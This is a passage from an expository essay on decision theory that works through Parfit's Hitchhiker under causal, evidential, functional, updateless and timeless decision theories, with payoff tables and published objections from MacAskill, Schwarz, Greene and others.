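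For the hitchhiker the graph is simpler, because she has nothing to decide in the desert.

| Node | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| F(city), her function's output on seeing the city | Nothing else in the graph; this is the node she sets |
| Whether the driver judges correctly | Nothing else in the graph; 0.99 yes, 0.01 no |
| The driver's prediction | F(city) and whether the driver judges correctly |
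| Where the hitchhiker ends up | The prediction |
| Whether she pays | F(city), if she is in the city |
| Payoff | Where she ends up and whether she pays |

The node F(city) has arrows to both the act and the prediction, so setting it to "refuse" changes both. In a CDT graph, the do( ) operation would leave no connection between the act and the prediction.

| F(city) | Driver | Probability | Result | Payoff | Probability × payoff |
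|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Right | 0.99 | Rescued, pays | −1,000 | −990 |
| Pay | Wrong | 0.01 | Left in the desert | −1,000,000 | −10,000 |
| Refuse | Right | 0.99 | Left in the desert | −1,000,000 | −990,000 |
| Refuse | Wrong | 0.01 | Rescued, refuses | 0 | 0 |

"Pay" comes to −10,990 and "refuse" to −990,000, the same figures as before the interview for someone who would pay and someone who would refuse. An FDT agent still uses these figures at the cash machine. The transparent Newcomb problem gives the same result. Yudkowsky and Soares's formulas give $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking it (assuming that the agent would take the $1,000 if box B were empty), and subtracting $1,001,000 from each yields the hitchhiker's two figures. The driver can be much less than 99% reliable. With reliability r, "pay" scores −1,000r − 1,000,000(1 − r) and "refuse" scores −1,000,000r,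 so paying has the higher expected value once r is above about 50.03%. These calculations assume that the driver's guess, which is based on the agent's face, depends on the agent's decision function, and that is open to question.

Oddly, when she considers refusing, she pictures a world in which she is probably dying in the desert, even though she is standing in the city. She is working out what the world would be like if the function she is now running gave the answer "refuse", and in most such worlds the driver left her behind and she never reached the cash machine. She doesn't doubt that she is in the city or believe that refusing would cause a change in the past.

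One objection is that the hitchhiker could reason her way to "pay", notice that she is safe, and then keep the money. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this objection for the ordinary Newcomb problem by saying that any second thoughts are part of the same function. Here, if her second thoughts end in refusal, then F(city) was "refuse" all along, and a driver who understands her would have foreseen it.

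The formula as printed has a defect that doesn't show up in the hitchhiker's case. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games*, a post on LessWrong, describes a game between two copies of an agent, one a guard and the other an inmate. Each must cooperate or defect without communicating. If both cooperate, the inmate gets 3 and the guard 4; if both defect, the inmate gets −1 and the guard 0. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Since the copies see different things, their choices are two separate nodes, F(guard) and F(inmate), and setting one doesn't change the other. Both copies therefore defect, although an agent choosing a policy for both roles would have them cooperate. Dai's 2010 revision of UDT fixed a very similar problem. In a footnote to their paper, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they, too, prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies. A reader's comment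 pointing this out persuaded the post's author that the problem lies in the simple formula and not in FDT as such.

### Which ingredient does the work

FDT differs from CDT in two ways, and the hitchhiker's survival could be due to either. She chooses a function's output instead of an act, and she stops treating "I am in the city" as fixed. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation published in 2021, offers a way to separate the two. In it, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published the TDT and FDT papers, classifies decision theories by three independent choices. An agent may identify with her algorithm or with a particular physical object. She may compare options by conditioning, as in EDT, or by intervening, as in CDT. She may use everything she has observed or judge from some prior state of belief. These choices give eight combinations,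 and it does not take long to work out what the hitchhiker does under each.

| What she supposes, and how | "I am in the city" fixed | "I am in the city" not fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Her act, by conditioning | Refuses (this is EDT) | Pays |
| Her act, by intervening | Refuses (this is CDT) | Refuses |
| Her function's output, by conditioning | Refuses | Pays |
| Her function's output, by intervening | Refuses | Pays (this is FDT) |

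With the observation fixed, she refuses in every row. For example, when the agent who intervenes on F(city) sets it to "refuse", 99% of the probability moves to the desert. But if she then considers only worlds in which she is in the city, she discards that 99% and is left with the cases where the driver wrongly predicted she would pay. Refusing then gives her 0 and paying gives her −1,000, so she refuses.

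Yudkowsky and Soares come close to making this mistake. Their expression for what the agent maximises on seeing a full box still includes the full box among the things she takes as given. Read literally, that condition would make an FDT agent take both boxes, as CDT recommends. But their arithmetic, general formula and verbal explanation all omit it, so it looks like a leftover from the CDT calculation a few lines above.

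An agent who ignores her observation of where she is usually pays, even if she doesn't reason about decision functions. An evidential agent who chooses a policy before the interview and keeps to it will choose to pay, for the same reason that she said yes when the driver had blindfolded her. A CDT agent is the exception. If she ignores where she is but still intervenes only on her act, she refuses, as she did when blindfolded. She could come to pay by also counting the prediction among the things that vary with her choice, as FDT does, or simply by choosing from an earlier standpoint. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who took part in the exchange, had been thinking of FDT as roughly "updateless CDT", in which the agent asks causally which policy to have. Before the interview, the answer is uncontroversially to pay, because having that policy causes her to have an honest face.

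So every agent in the table who pays does so without updating on having reached town, but only those who reason by intervention also need to treat the choice as the output of a decision function. Garrabrant calls the algorithm question the heart of FDT. That may be right for the theory as a whole, since Yudkowsky and Soares also use the function to distinguish a prediction from a mere correlation, such as that between a habit and a disease caused by the same gene. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, however, not updating on the observation matters more.

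### Whether TDT pays without being updateless

The table covers only one of the two ways to update on an observation, so it may not refute Arbital's remark about TDT. It seems to because, in its third and fourth rows, a TDT agent refuses to pay if she updates on seeing the city and then sets her computation's output.

In Pearl's method for counterfactuals, an agent first uses what she has observed to revise her beliefs about the background facts. She then changes the variable she is interested in and recalculates everything that depends on it, including, if necessary, the thing she observed. Suppose she sees wet grass and wonders what would have happened had the sprinkler been off. She uses the wet grass to work out whether it also rained, then recalculates whether the grass would have been wet with the sprinkler off.

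For the hitchhiker the relevant background fact is whether the driver judged her correctly. Let c be her credence, before the trip, that F(city) is "pay". Once she sees the city, her credence that the driver judged correctly becomes

0.99c / (0.99c + 0.01(1 − c))

If c is one half, this is 0.99, the same as before. She supposes that F(city) is "refuse". A driver who judges correctly would have left her in the desert, so refusing scores −990,000 and paying scores −10,990. She pays, even though she has updated on being in the city. She used that observation to form her beliefs about the driver, but didn't hold it fixed when she supposed a different output. Arbital's sentence about having died in the desert describes this reasoning.

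The result fails, however, if she is almost sure that she would refuse. Suppose c is one in a thousand. When she finds herself in the city, she concludes that the driver has probably misjudged her, and her credence in a correct judgement drops to about 0.09. A person the driver misjudges does better as a refuser than as a payer, so refusing now scores about −90,000 and paying about −910,000. She therefore refuses, as she expected to, and would do so for any c below about 1%. A UDT or FDT agent doesn't have this problem, because she never revises the driver's 99% accuracy after arriving.

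This way of updating also explains why TDT and UDT disagree about counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives her $10,000, provided he predicts that she would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. In Dai's analysis, a UDT agent pays, because a policy of paying gains her $4,950 on average. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* records that a TDT agent refuses. The coin doesn't depend on her computation, so when she supposes a different output the coin still shows heads, and paying only loses her $100. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, whether she is in the city does depend on her computation, so it changes when she supposes a different output. Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher in the exchange, says that TDT already had the idea that an agent controls her policy, "just not coupled with the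 actual updatelessness part". Arbital's remark is therefore wrong about a TDT agent who holds the city fixed, but right about one who lets it vary with her output, unless she begins nearly certain that she will refuse.

### Supposing an output that the function doesn't have

All three rules require the agent to consider what would happen if her function gave each of its possible outputs. But a function has only one output for a given input. If F(city) is "pay", that is as necessary as 6,288 + 1,048 being 7,336, and there is no possible world in which it is "refuse". The argument for paying depends on the figure of −990,000, which is then the value of an impossible outcome.

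Philosophers often analyse "if A were true, B would be true" by looking at the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true, but a false mathematical sentence is true in no possible world. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they would like an operation that takes a mathematical sentence and returns the agent's probabilities on the supposition that it is true, but they don't know how to define one. Instead, they have the agent start with a graph that already shows what depends on the function, and apply Pearl's do( ) to it. The graph for the hitchhiker works because whoever drew it included an arrow from F(city) to the prediction. Pearl explained how to discover causal arrows by observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for arrows of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Dai's rule has the same gap, because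 he leaves P_Y to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and says that how it should work is unsolved.

Asking what would happen if the agent used a different function doesn't help either. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent who imagines using each function on a list of alternatives and copies the best. But the driver predicts what the agent's actual function will do. To get the right answer, she must imagine the driver responding as if that function behaved like the alternative, which is the supposition she was trying to avoid.

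Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this gap is FDT's main drawback compared with CDT, but they consider it a technical problem rather than a philosophical one. Mathematicians reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though it may turn out that it couldn't be. An FDT agent also needs only a small part of the general theory, enough to tell how a prediction of her would differ if her function's output did. People seem to manage this well enough when they notice that someone is predicting them. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky had also argued that any deterministic agent faces this difficulty, because weighing her options means imagining her own reasoning ending in ways that it won't. A TDT agent at least doesn't know which of the imagined worlds are impossible until she has decided. But a CDT agent facing an exact simulation of herself imagines the two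 giving different answers, which she could tell at once is impossible.

This reply shows that other theories have a similar problem, but it doesn't supply the missing probabilities. Schwarz develops the objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, and published his objections after the journal rejected it. His basic complaint is that the theory is unfinished, because its expected utilities are averages over what would happen on an impossible supposition, and the paper doesn't explain how to compute those averages. He gives three reasons to doubt that the details will be easy to fill in.

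When mathematicians suppose something false, as in a proof that there is no largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. Every statement follows from a mathematical falsehood. If the hitchhiker reasoned this way from the false supposition that F(city) is "refuse", she could conclude that the driver would leave her in the desert, but also that the driver would take her to the city, or any other statement. She needs a way to draw the first conclusion without the others.

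Her revised credences may also fail to be probabilities. When she supposes that F(city) is "refuse", she presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. But if those axioms entail that F(city) is "pay", she gives probability zero to a consequence of what she is certain of, which the laws of probability forbid. This undermines Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a theorem by James Joyce, which derives expected utility maximisation from simpler principles of preference, applies to FDT as well as to CDT.

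Schwarz's remaining worry is that the supposition "FDT outputs 'refuse' in this problem" covers every follower of FDT who has ever faced the problem, not just one person in one city. It isn't clear what else should change along with it. If a different answer here would also mean a different answer to some other problem, the hitchhiker might pay or refuse because of what happens in that other problem.

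He also asks why she has to suppose something impossible. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who pays in this situation, or the kind who refuses. Both kinds exist, so neither supposition contradicts arithmetic. This suggestion works well in Parfit's Hitchhiker. If she were a would-refuser, her face would have given her away and the driver would almost certainly have left, so the two scores are again −10,990 and −990,000. The calculation needs only ordinary facts about dispositions and faces. The impossible supposition is more useful where there is no such causal link, as with two calculators or two reasoners on opposite sides of the universe, because the other would have been just the same if one of them had been a different kind of agent.

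Dai prefers to avoid the problem by treating the function's output as an unknown mathematical fact and conditioning on it, as an EDT agent conditions on her act. According to the exchange, this is one reason he declined to be listed as a co-author of the FDT paper. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before they are proved, provides such conditional probabilities but not the interventions in FDT's formula. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a post from September 2022, gives an argument for conditioning. Real agents can only approximate an ideal theory, and two agents will do so in slightly different ways. They are then running different functions, so when one intervenes on her own output, the other's doesn't change. If she conditions on her output instead, she still takes the correlation between their outputs into account. But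 conditioning runs into trouble when the agent is certain that a hypothetical outcome won't occur, as with the EDT hitchhiker who was sure she would pay. Demski also cites a puzzle called Troll Bridge, in which he thinks the evidential approach fails and versions of FDT often succeed.

None of these proposals has become the accepted account. *Functional decision theory has open problems within it, but it is correct* defends FDT but still lists logical counterfactuals among the major open problems. Discussion in 2026 has been more about what the theories are for than about the missing formula. *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, posted in July, urges decision theorists to state what they assume about agents and worlds. Dai replied that his first post on UDT was already quite explicit about this, since it treats the universe as a program. Another July post, *reframing lesswrong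 style decision theory as commitment*, suggests that theories like UDT and FDT concern which commitments to make, and that academic decision theorists have been answering a different question. If so, the impossible supposition matters less for the hitchhiker, because making a commitment in the desert is an ordinary event with ordinary effects. But CDT and EDT agents would also commit themselves there if they could, and the original story gives them no way to do so.

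## What the driver must know about the agent

The calculations so far describe the driver only by her accuracy: she is right 99 times in 100. But FDT recommends paying only if her prediction depends on the hitchhiker's decision function, and a driver could be very accurate without knowing anything about that function.

### Beliefs, dispositions and intentions

Parfit's motorist reveals his beliefs by blushing when he promises to pay but believes that he won't. David Gauthier, a Canadian philosopher who tried to derive morality from self-interest, assumed instead in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that people can see one another's dispositions. Greene illustrates this with a case that Gauthier adapted from David Hume. In it, my crops will be ready next week and yours in two weeks. We would both do better by harvesting together, but once you have helped me, helping you takes work and gains me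 nothing. If you can see that I am disposed not to help you, you won't help me, and we each harvest alone.

In a third version, from *Are intentions reasons?* (Broome 2001), a shepherd leading his flock down a mountain meets a wolf in a narrow pass. If the wolf attacks, it will probably catch only a scrawny sheep, but half the flock will die of fright or fall over a cliff. Both would do better if the wolf let the flock through and the shepherd then handed over his juiciest lamb. The wolf can tell what the shepherd intends. Once the flock is safe on the plain, the shepherd will have nothing to gain by giving up the lamb, so he doesn't intend to, and the wolf attacks. Broome argues that forming an intention doesn't create a reason to act on it, so making up his mind more firmly wouldn't give the shepherd a reason to hand over the lamb.

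Greene assigns the same payoffs to all three stories, $1,000 for the later sacrifice and $1,000,000 for the earlier benefit, so that they differ only in what the other party can see. He then argues that this difference doesn't matter, because the other party cares about the later act and the inner state is only evidence of it. A driver who can tell that the hitchhiker believes she will pay, but who expects her to change her mind at the cash machine, will leave her behind. The driver will take her if she believes she won't pay but the driver expects her to change her mind. Similarly, a disposition may fade before harvest time, and the shepherd may drop his intention on the plain.

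For Greene, a transparent agent is just one whom others can reliably predict. For example, she might have a 90% chance of rescue if she would pay and a 10% chance if she wouldn't.

Greene seems right about what the driver wants. But the driver must decide before she is paid, so she has to rely on something she can observe now, and her choice of evidence affects who gets a lift. If she goes only by what hitchhikers believe they will do, a hitchhiker does best if she sincerely but wrongly expects to pay, because she gets the lift and keeps her money. The standard story excludes this strategy by making the driver reliable about the payment itself, so self-deceivers can't regularly fool her.

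### When the reward goes to the intention

In *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983), an eccentric billionaire rewards an intention, whether or not you act on it. He will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and the money reaches your account hours before it is time to drink. The contract forbids hypnosis and outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

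In Kavka's toxin puzzle, you can't earn the money by planning to change your mind after midnight, because then you don't intend to drink. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting constrain our intentions, much as our evidence constrains our beliefs, so you can't form an intention just because having it would benefit you. According to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, most, though not all, philosophers who discuss the case agree that an ordinary rational person couldn't form the intention to drink simply by deciding to.

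Greene uses Kavka's toxin puzzle to show how paying for a predicted action differs from paying for an intention. Under Kavka's rule, a billionaire pays a million dollars if the agent intends at midnight to drink a toxin later. An agent who always does what is best at the time would choose, if she could, to have the intention before midnight and drop it afterwards, and she would still get the million. If the billionaire instead pays only if he reliably predicts at midnight that she will drink, she probably gets nothing, because he will probably foresee her refusal. Parfit's Hitchhiker has the same structure as this second version. If she arranges for someone to pour the toxin down her throat, she is sure to win under the prediction rule. She may still not win under Kavka's rule, because the arrangement ensures that she will drink but not that she intends to.

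The contrast is less clear for an agent who knows herself well. Greene asks what she would choose if having the intention were an option, but if Kavka is right, she can intend to drink only if she expects to drink. If her expectations about herself are accurate, she expects to drink only if she will drink. For her the scanner is as good as a predictor, and she loses the million under either rule. The two rules give different results for people who misjudge themselves.

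Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, runs into this problem when he works out the best strategy against an imperfect scanner. Suppose the scanner catches 80% of lies and accepts 90% of true statements, and the illness is as bad as losing $100,000. Someone who intends to drink and says so can expect $800,000. Someone who doesn't intend to drink does best by lying, and can expect $200,000. Intending to drink has the higher expected value, but Wapner says the model fails because a rational person who knows she will have no reason to drink can't form that intention. A causal theorist can make the same complaint about the hitchhiker's figures, which show that agents who would pay do better, but not that a hitchhiker can become such an agent by wanting to.

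*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a post from July 2026, suggests that a human hitchhiker who can't make herself look trustworthy might still become genuinely willing to pay by dwelling on her gratitude to the driver. This could well get her the ride. But the story stipulates that paying leaves her worse off, and this would no longer be true because her gratitude would have changed what she wants.

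### The driver's calculation

The driver has a decision of her own to make. She is selfish, and the trip costs her fuel and time, so she should offer the ride only if

chance of payment × fee > cost of the detour

With a fee of $1,000 and a detour that costs her $200, she needs a better than 20% chance of payment.

To work out the chance that a traveller she reads as honest will pay, the driver needs to know how reliable her readings are and how common would-payers are. Her reliability is how often she reads a would-payer as honest and a would-refuser as dishonest. Suppose that 10% of travellers are would-payers, so that 1,000 travellers include 100 would-payers and 900 would-refusers. If she is 99% reliable, she reads 99 of the would-payers and 9 of the would-refusers as honest, so the chance of payment is 99/108, or about 92%. If she is 54% reliable, which is roughly what experiments find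 when ordinary people judge whether a stranger is lying, she reads 54 would-payers and 414 would-refusers as honest, so the chance is 54/468, or about 12%.

| Reliability | Chance of payment after an "honest" reading | Expected fee | Chance of payment after a "dishonest" reading | Expected fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | $917 | 0.1% | $1 |
| 80% | 31% | $308 | 3% | $27 |
| 54% | 12% | $115 | 9% | $86 |

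If the driver reads faces with 54% reliability, the hitchhiker's face should hardly affect her decision. She should take everyone if the detour costs less than $86 and no one if it costs more than $115. Being someone who would pay improves the hitchhiker's chances only if the cost is between those figures. If the detour costs $200, she should take a hitchhiker she judges honest only if her readings are more than 69% reliable.

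This limits how far the problem extends to everyday life. Since a predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, Greene infers that cases like the hitchhiker's are common. Tenure, parole, marriage and security clearances all seem to depend on someone's prediction of what we will do. Greene is right about what the hitchhiker stands to gain if the driver acts on her prediction, but a selfish driver has little reason to act on a weak prediction. Parole boards and tenure committees usually have more evidence than a person's face.

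The driver must also know what share of travellers would pay. If only 1% would, an "honest" reading at 99% reliability means only an even chance of payment, so a driver facing a $600 detour should leave everyone behind, including the few who would pay. If 90% would, even a "dishonest" reading at 54% reliability leaves an 88% chance of payment, so the driver should take everyone, including those who would refuse to pay.

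A single reliability figure also combines two different mistakes, disbelieving a true promise and believing a false one, which Wapner's model treats separately. In the earlier case where 10% of travellers would pay, a driver who believes 90% of true promises and catches 80% of false ones can expect $333 after an "honest" reading. If she instead believes 80% of true promises and catches 90% of false ones, she can expect $471. Since most travellers would refuse to pay, she gains more from catching liars than from recognising honest people. The hitchhiker is almost indifferent between the two drivers. At the standard payoffs, it is better to be someone who would pay as long as the two percentages add up to at least slightly more than 100 and the driver acts on her readings.

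### Reading a face

The driver doesn't need to know the hitchhiker's decision function, only something that predicts whether he will pay. If people's shoes predicted payment as well as their faces do, she could use their shoes instead. But to a hitchhiker who follows FDT, it matters whether her prediction depends on his decision function.

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish a prediction from a symptom. They imagine a lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives most of them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion doesn't depend on what she decides. The prediction in Newcomb's problem does depend on the agent's decision, because the predictor has an accurate mental representation of the agent's decision function. An imperfect representation weakens this dependence but doesn't remove it, just as two calculators that might malfunction still depend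 on the same calculation. A coincidental similarity creates no dependence. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

Suppose the driver knows nothing about decision theory and has only learned that people with a certain tightness around the mouth tend not to pay. Does that tightness depend on how the agent makes decisions, as a calculator's answer depends on its calculation, or is it incidental, like the calculator's colour?

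According to Arbital's explanation, what the hitchhiker's algorithm would output in the city determines both whether she pays and her "helpless knowledge" of whether she will pay, which she can't keep off her face. The hitchhiker therefore does the modelling herself. In the desert, she works out what she would do at the cash machine and reaches the same answer that she would reach there. The driver only has to read that answer from her face, and can do so without understanding how the hitchhiker reached it. The driver's follow-up questions help because they make the hitchhiker do the calculation before the driver judges her face.

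Greene gives an everyday example in which the same person is both predictor and predicted. Someone who can't face his usual four laps of the park tries to get himself out of the house by agreeing to run only three. If he foresees that he will want to keep going after the third lap, the deal no longer motivates him, and he doesn't run at all.

Arbital's explanation works only if the hitchhiker predicts her own behaviour well and her face shows that prediction. It doesn't apply if she has never considered what she would do in the city, because she then has no prediction to show, or if the driver judges her by her accent, which doesn't show her reasoning.

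Soares points out that a predictor may capture only the part of an agent that makes the decision, so the driver need not model the whole person. The driver might not know what the hitchhiker would draw if given a pencil, yet still know whether she would pay, because that depends on a short calculation about money and survival. Soares allows that when people are still torn between decision theories, much more of their thinking affects the choice. Presumably they are also harder to predict.

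### Predictors who don't model anyone

The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that most predictors model the agent even this closely. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem while the English tend to take both, and that the predictor goes by nationality. She might instead go by your past behaviour, or paint the transparent box your favourite colour, knowing you will struggle to leave it. None of these methods seems to involve running your algorithm, so FDT would apparently treat the prediction as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. Similarly, if the driver has found that Scots pay and the English don't, an FDT hitchhiker would conclude that getting the ride doesn't depend on her choice, and refuse to pay. MacAskill objects that the original case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how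 the predictor made the prediction.

Demski, replying to MacAskill, is willing to accept some of these refusals. He says FDT may treat problems in which the agent's act is merely evidence of the prediction differently from problems in which the prediction depends on her function. He also thinks a prediction based on nationality may still depend slightly on the agent's function. Suppose 10% of Scots take both boxes because of a fairy tale they read as children. If one of them had decided otherwise, the rest of that 10% might have too, and the predictor would have learned something slightly different about Scots.

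Past behaviour seems to fit this reply better than nationality does. If the hitchhiker has been in the same position before, her earlier choice was an output of the same function. With a driver who relies purely on nationality, *Pragmatic FDT* says that a Scot who understands the driver's method should refuse to pay, since she would have got the ride anyway. This is sensible if FDT is about what depends on one's decision, but it means that FDT doesn't always recommend paying when the driver is accurate.

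### Where the verdict flips

MacAskill also argues that tiny changes in the predictor would reverse FDT's recommendation. In a desert version of his case, some people have a body chemistry that inclines them to keep promises and also gives them a scent that attracts passing camels, which carry them to the city. An FDT agent in the city would refuse to pay the camel's owner, because the camel wasn't predicting anything. But if a driver notices the scent, knows what it means, and picks up the people who have it, an FDT agent would presumably pay her. Between these cases are drivers who only partly understand what the scent means, and at some point in that range a trivial difference between two drivers would switch the agent from refusing to paying.

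Demski answers that any theory that compares expected utilities has tipping points. CDT's advice can also flip when an agent becomes slightly more confident that one thing causes another. It is easy to find the tipping point for the hitchhiker if she weighs the possibilities by their probability, as *Pragmatic FDT* recommends. Let q be the probability that the driver's guess depends on her function, with 99% reliability. Otherwise, she gets a ride with some fixed chance p, whatever she would do. Judged from before the interview, would-payers gain

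979,010q − 1,000p(1 − q)

Even if p is 1, this is positive once q is above about 0.1%. So a hitchhiker who thinks there is a one in five hundred chance that the driver is reading her decision should pay. It is therefore odd that *Pragmatic FDT* says an agent should usually take both boxes when the predictor is a perceptive person with good instincts. When the stakes are a million against a thousand, a weak connection between the decision and the prediction should be enough to justify taking one box.

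This answers MacAskill if the hitchhiker is unsure how the driver works. It doesn't help if she knows exactly how the driver works but it is unclear whether that counts as modelling her. Yudkowsky and Soares mention weaker dependence, which suggests that dependence comes in degrees, but they don't say how to measure it.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* (June 2026) against the obvious measure, which is how likely the driver is to predict payment given that the hitchhiker's function outputs "pay". This would also count a driver who looks only for a gene that payers tend to have, because the hitchhiker's paying is evidence that she has the gene. FDT would then become updateless EDT and tell people not to smoke in the lesion case. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help, because we could add an algorithm that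 detects the lesion and makes its carriers ill. The objection is strong, because FDT needs a relation that is stricter than correlation but looser than being an exact copy, and nobody has defined one.

### Which function a brain computes

MacAskill's remaining objection applies even to a driver who simulates the hitchhiker perfectly. Imagine a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It could be giving the negative of each correct answer, or it could be doing the same sums as ours in a notation where the minus sign has the opposite meaning. Nothing inside the calculator determines which description is right. MacAskill thinks the same is true of brains, so on this view there is no fact about whether the driver and the hitchhiker compute the same function.

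He adds that, on most accounts of physical computation, a single process computes many functions at once, depending on how we interpret its states. Under some interpretation, part of the US economy might happen to compute the hitchhiker's function. If she supposed that she would refuse to pay, she would also have to suppose that the economy was different.

*Pragmatic FDT* replies that an agent needs only a usable translation between the two processes. We can translate the foreign calculator's answers into ours by changing the sign, and which machine is "really" adding doesn't matter. Similarly, the hitchhiker's function may output "pay" while the driver thinks "she's good for it", and anyone can match the two. By contrast, nobody has found a translation that would let the hitchhiker work out how her choice affects the economy.

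This handles the minus signs well, but it depends heavily on the translation. The hitchhiker has one input, the city, and two possible outputs. A tossed coin also has two outcomes, so we can always label them afterwards to match what the hitchhiker did. The coin doesn't count because nobody could have said beforehand which side went with paying. To show that the driver is different, we need to see her succeed repeatedly and rule out that she is relying on something like a gene. *Pragmatic FDT* suggests randomised trials. An experimenter could persuade a randomly chosen half of a group of travellers to become would-payers, and see whether the driver's readings change accordingly.

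A causal theorist could accept a positive result without changing her advice. The trial would show only that changing someone's mind before the interview changes her face, which is ordinary cause and effect. The further claim that her choice at the cash machine determines what her face revealed hours earlier depends on treating the choice and the self-prediction as outputs of one function. Demski agrees that a good account of FDT must not bring in the US economy, but he thinks other people need facts about computation too. For example, if whether a creature is suffering depends on what its brain computes, there needs to be a fact about what its brain computes.

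## Whether better payoffs show a better theory

If the driver can reliably predict whether hitchhikers will pay, most of those who would pay leave the desert and most of those who would refuse die there. This suggests that a theory that recommends paying is better than one that recommends refusing. Philosophers call this the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, because one-boxers in Newcomb's problem ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart.

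Yudkowsky and Soares put more weight on this argument than on any other. They also complain that CDT agents need binding contracts and that EDT agents pay to avoid information, but they would recommend both practices if these were needed for agents to get more of what they want. They say that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT. It would be strange if her parents had to hide the textbooks on the correct theory of rationality in case she read them and did worse. A causal theorist could also be glad that her daughter followed FDT without concluding that FDT is the correct theory. She would be glad if her daughter had an honest face, since that also helps persuade drivers, but nobody thinks an honest face is a kind of rationality.

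### When would-payers do better

Let r₁ be the probability that the driver rescues a would-payer, and r₀ the probability that she rescues a would-refuser. Let V be the value of rescue and F the fee. If a free ride counts as 0, the two kinds of hitchhiker can expect

- would-payer: −r₁F − (1 − r₁)V
- would-refuser: −(1 − r₀)V

The difference between them is (r₁ − r₀)V − r₁F, so would-payers do better on average exactly when

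(r₁ − r₀) × V > r₁ × F

The left side is the value of the extra chance of rescue, and the right side is the fee multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For the standard driver, these are 980,000 and 990.

If the driver is equally reliable with both kinds of hitchhiker, then r₁ is her reliability r and r₀ is 1 − r. The condition becomes r > V/(2V − F), which at the standard payoffs gives the same 50.03% threshold as the FDT calculation. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, one-boxers do better than two-boxers only if the predictor is more than 50.05% reliable. The thresholds differ because a one-boxer gives up the $1,000 whether or not the predictor has filled the other box, while a would-payer pays the fee only if rescued. A driver who is barely better than chance leaves about half the would-payers behind, so being a would-payer costs about $500 on average, and the driver needs only about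 half as much of an edge over chance as Newcomb's predictor does.

These figures treat each dollar as equally valuable. Greene notes that the Newcomb threshold rises to roughly two-thirds if an extra dollar matters less the richer a person is. The hitchhiker's payoffs need no such correction because they already measure how much she values each outcome.

The formula also shows when the argument from success fails. Suppose a driver rescues every would-payer and 9,995 out of every 10,000 would-refusers. Being a would-payer then adds a chance of rescue worth $500 but costs $1,000, so would-refusers do better on average. An FDT agent, who scores her options by these same averages, would refuse to pay this driver. So the argument supports keeping the promise to pay only when the driver discriminates enough between the two kinds of hitchhiker.

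### The causalist reply

Causal theorists accept the payoff calculations. Their standard reply, from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1978), is that if a good predictor richly rewards people whom she expects to act irrationally, irrational people will get rich. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis agrees but prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, so that nobody thinks the irrational act causes the reward. He says that two-boxers like himself aren't rich because there was no million for them to take by the time they chose.

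The reply fits Parfit's Hitchhiker even better than it fits Newcomb's problem. A would-refuser whom the driver leaves behind never gets to choose between paying and refusing. Only people who reach the city make that choice, and everyone there who refuses ends up $1,000 better off than everyone who pays. If we should judge a choice only against what others achieved with the same options, refusing is the better choice. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, James Joyce likewise holds that we shouldn't think less of an agent because she meets a predictor who punishes rational dispositions.

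Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* opens with a conversation that illustrates the stand-off. Erica has taken one box and won a million dollars, while Chloe has taken both and won ten thousand. Although she won less, Chloe asks Erica what she was thinking. On a causal view this is a good question, because Erica would have had ten thousand more if she had taken both boxes, while Chloe would have had nothing if she had taken only one.

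Ahmed calls the claim that the two kinds of agent had different options the "opportunity defence". He argues that anyone who accepts the usual description of Frankfurt cases, which come from the debate about free will, can't use this defence. In a typical case, a man votes as he pleases, unaware that a neuroscientist would have changed his mind if he had been about to vote the other way. Many philosophers say that he had no opportunity to vote otherwise, even though nobody interfered. Similarly, the rescued would-payer seems to have had no opportunity for a free ride, because the driver would almost certainly have left her behind if she had been going to refuse to pay. By that standard, would-payers and would-refusers had the same two opportunities all along, a ride for $1,000 or no ride.

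Greene objects to the claim that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. He says it rewards people for a predicted act, which causal theorists happen to consider irrational. Similarly, the driver wants the money and doesn't care whether paying is rational. If she could sue for the fee and legal costs, a CDT agent would pay, so she would rescue the agent. Greene thinks causal theorists should admit that rational agents sometimes end up worse off, without blaming the predictor.

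He adds that in some cases nobody rewards anything. In one by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many slices, and God will expel her from Eden if she eats infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other slices, eating one more is a small gain and can't turn a finite number of eaten slices into an infinite one. If she always takes the act with the best effects, she eats them all and loses Eden.

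### Opening the box against evidentialists

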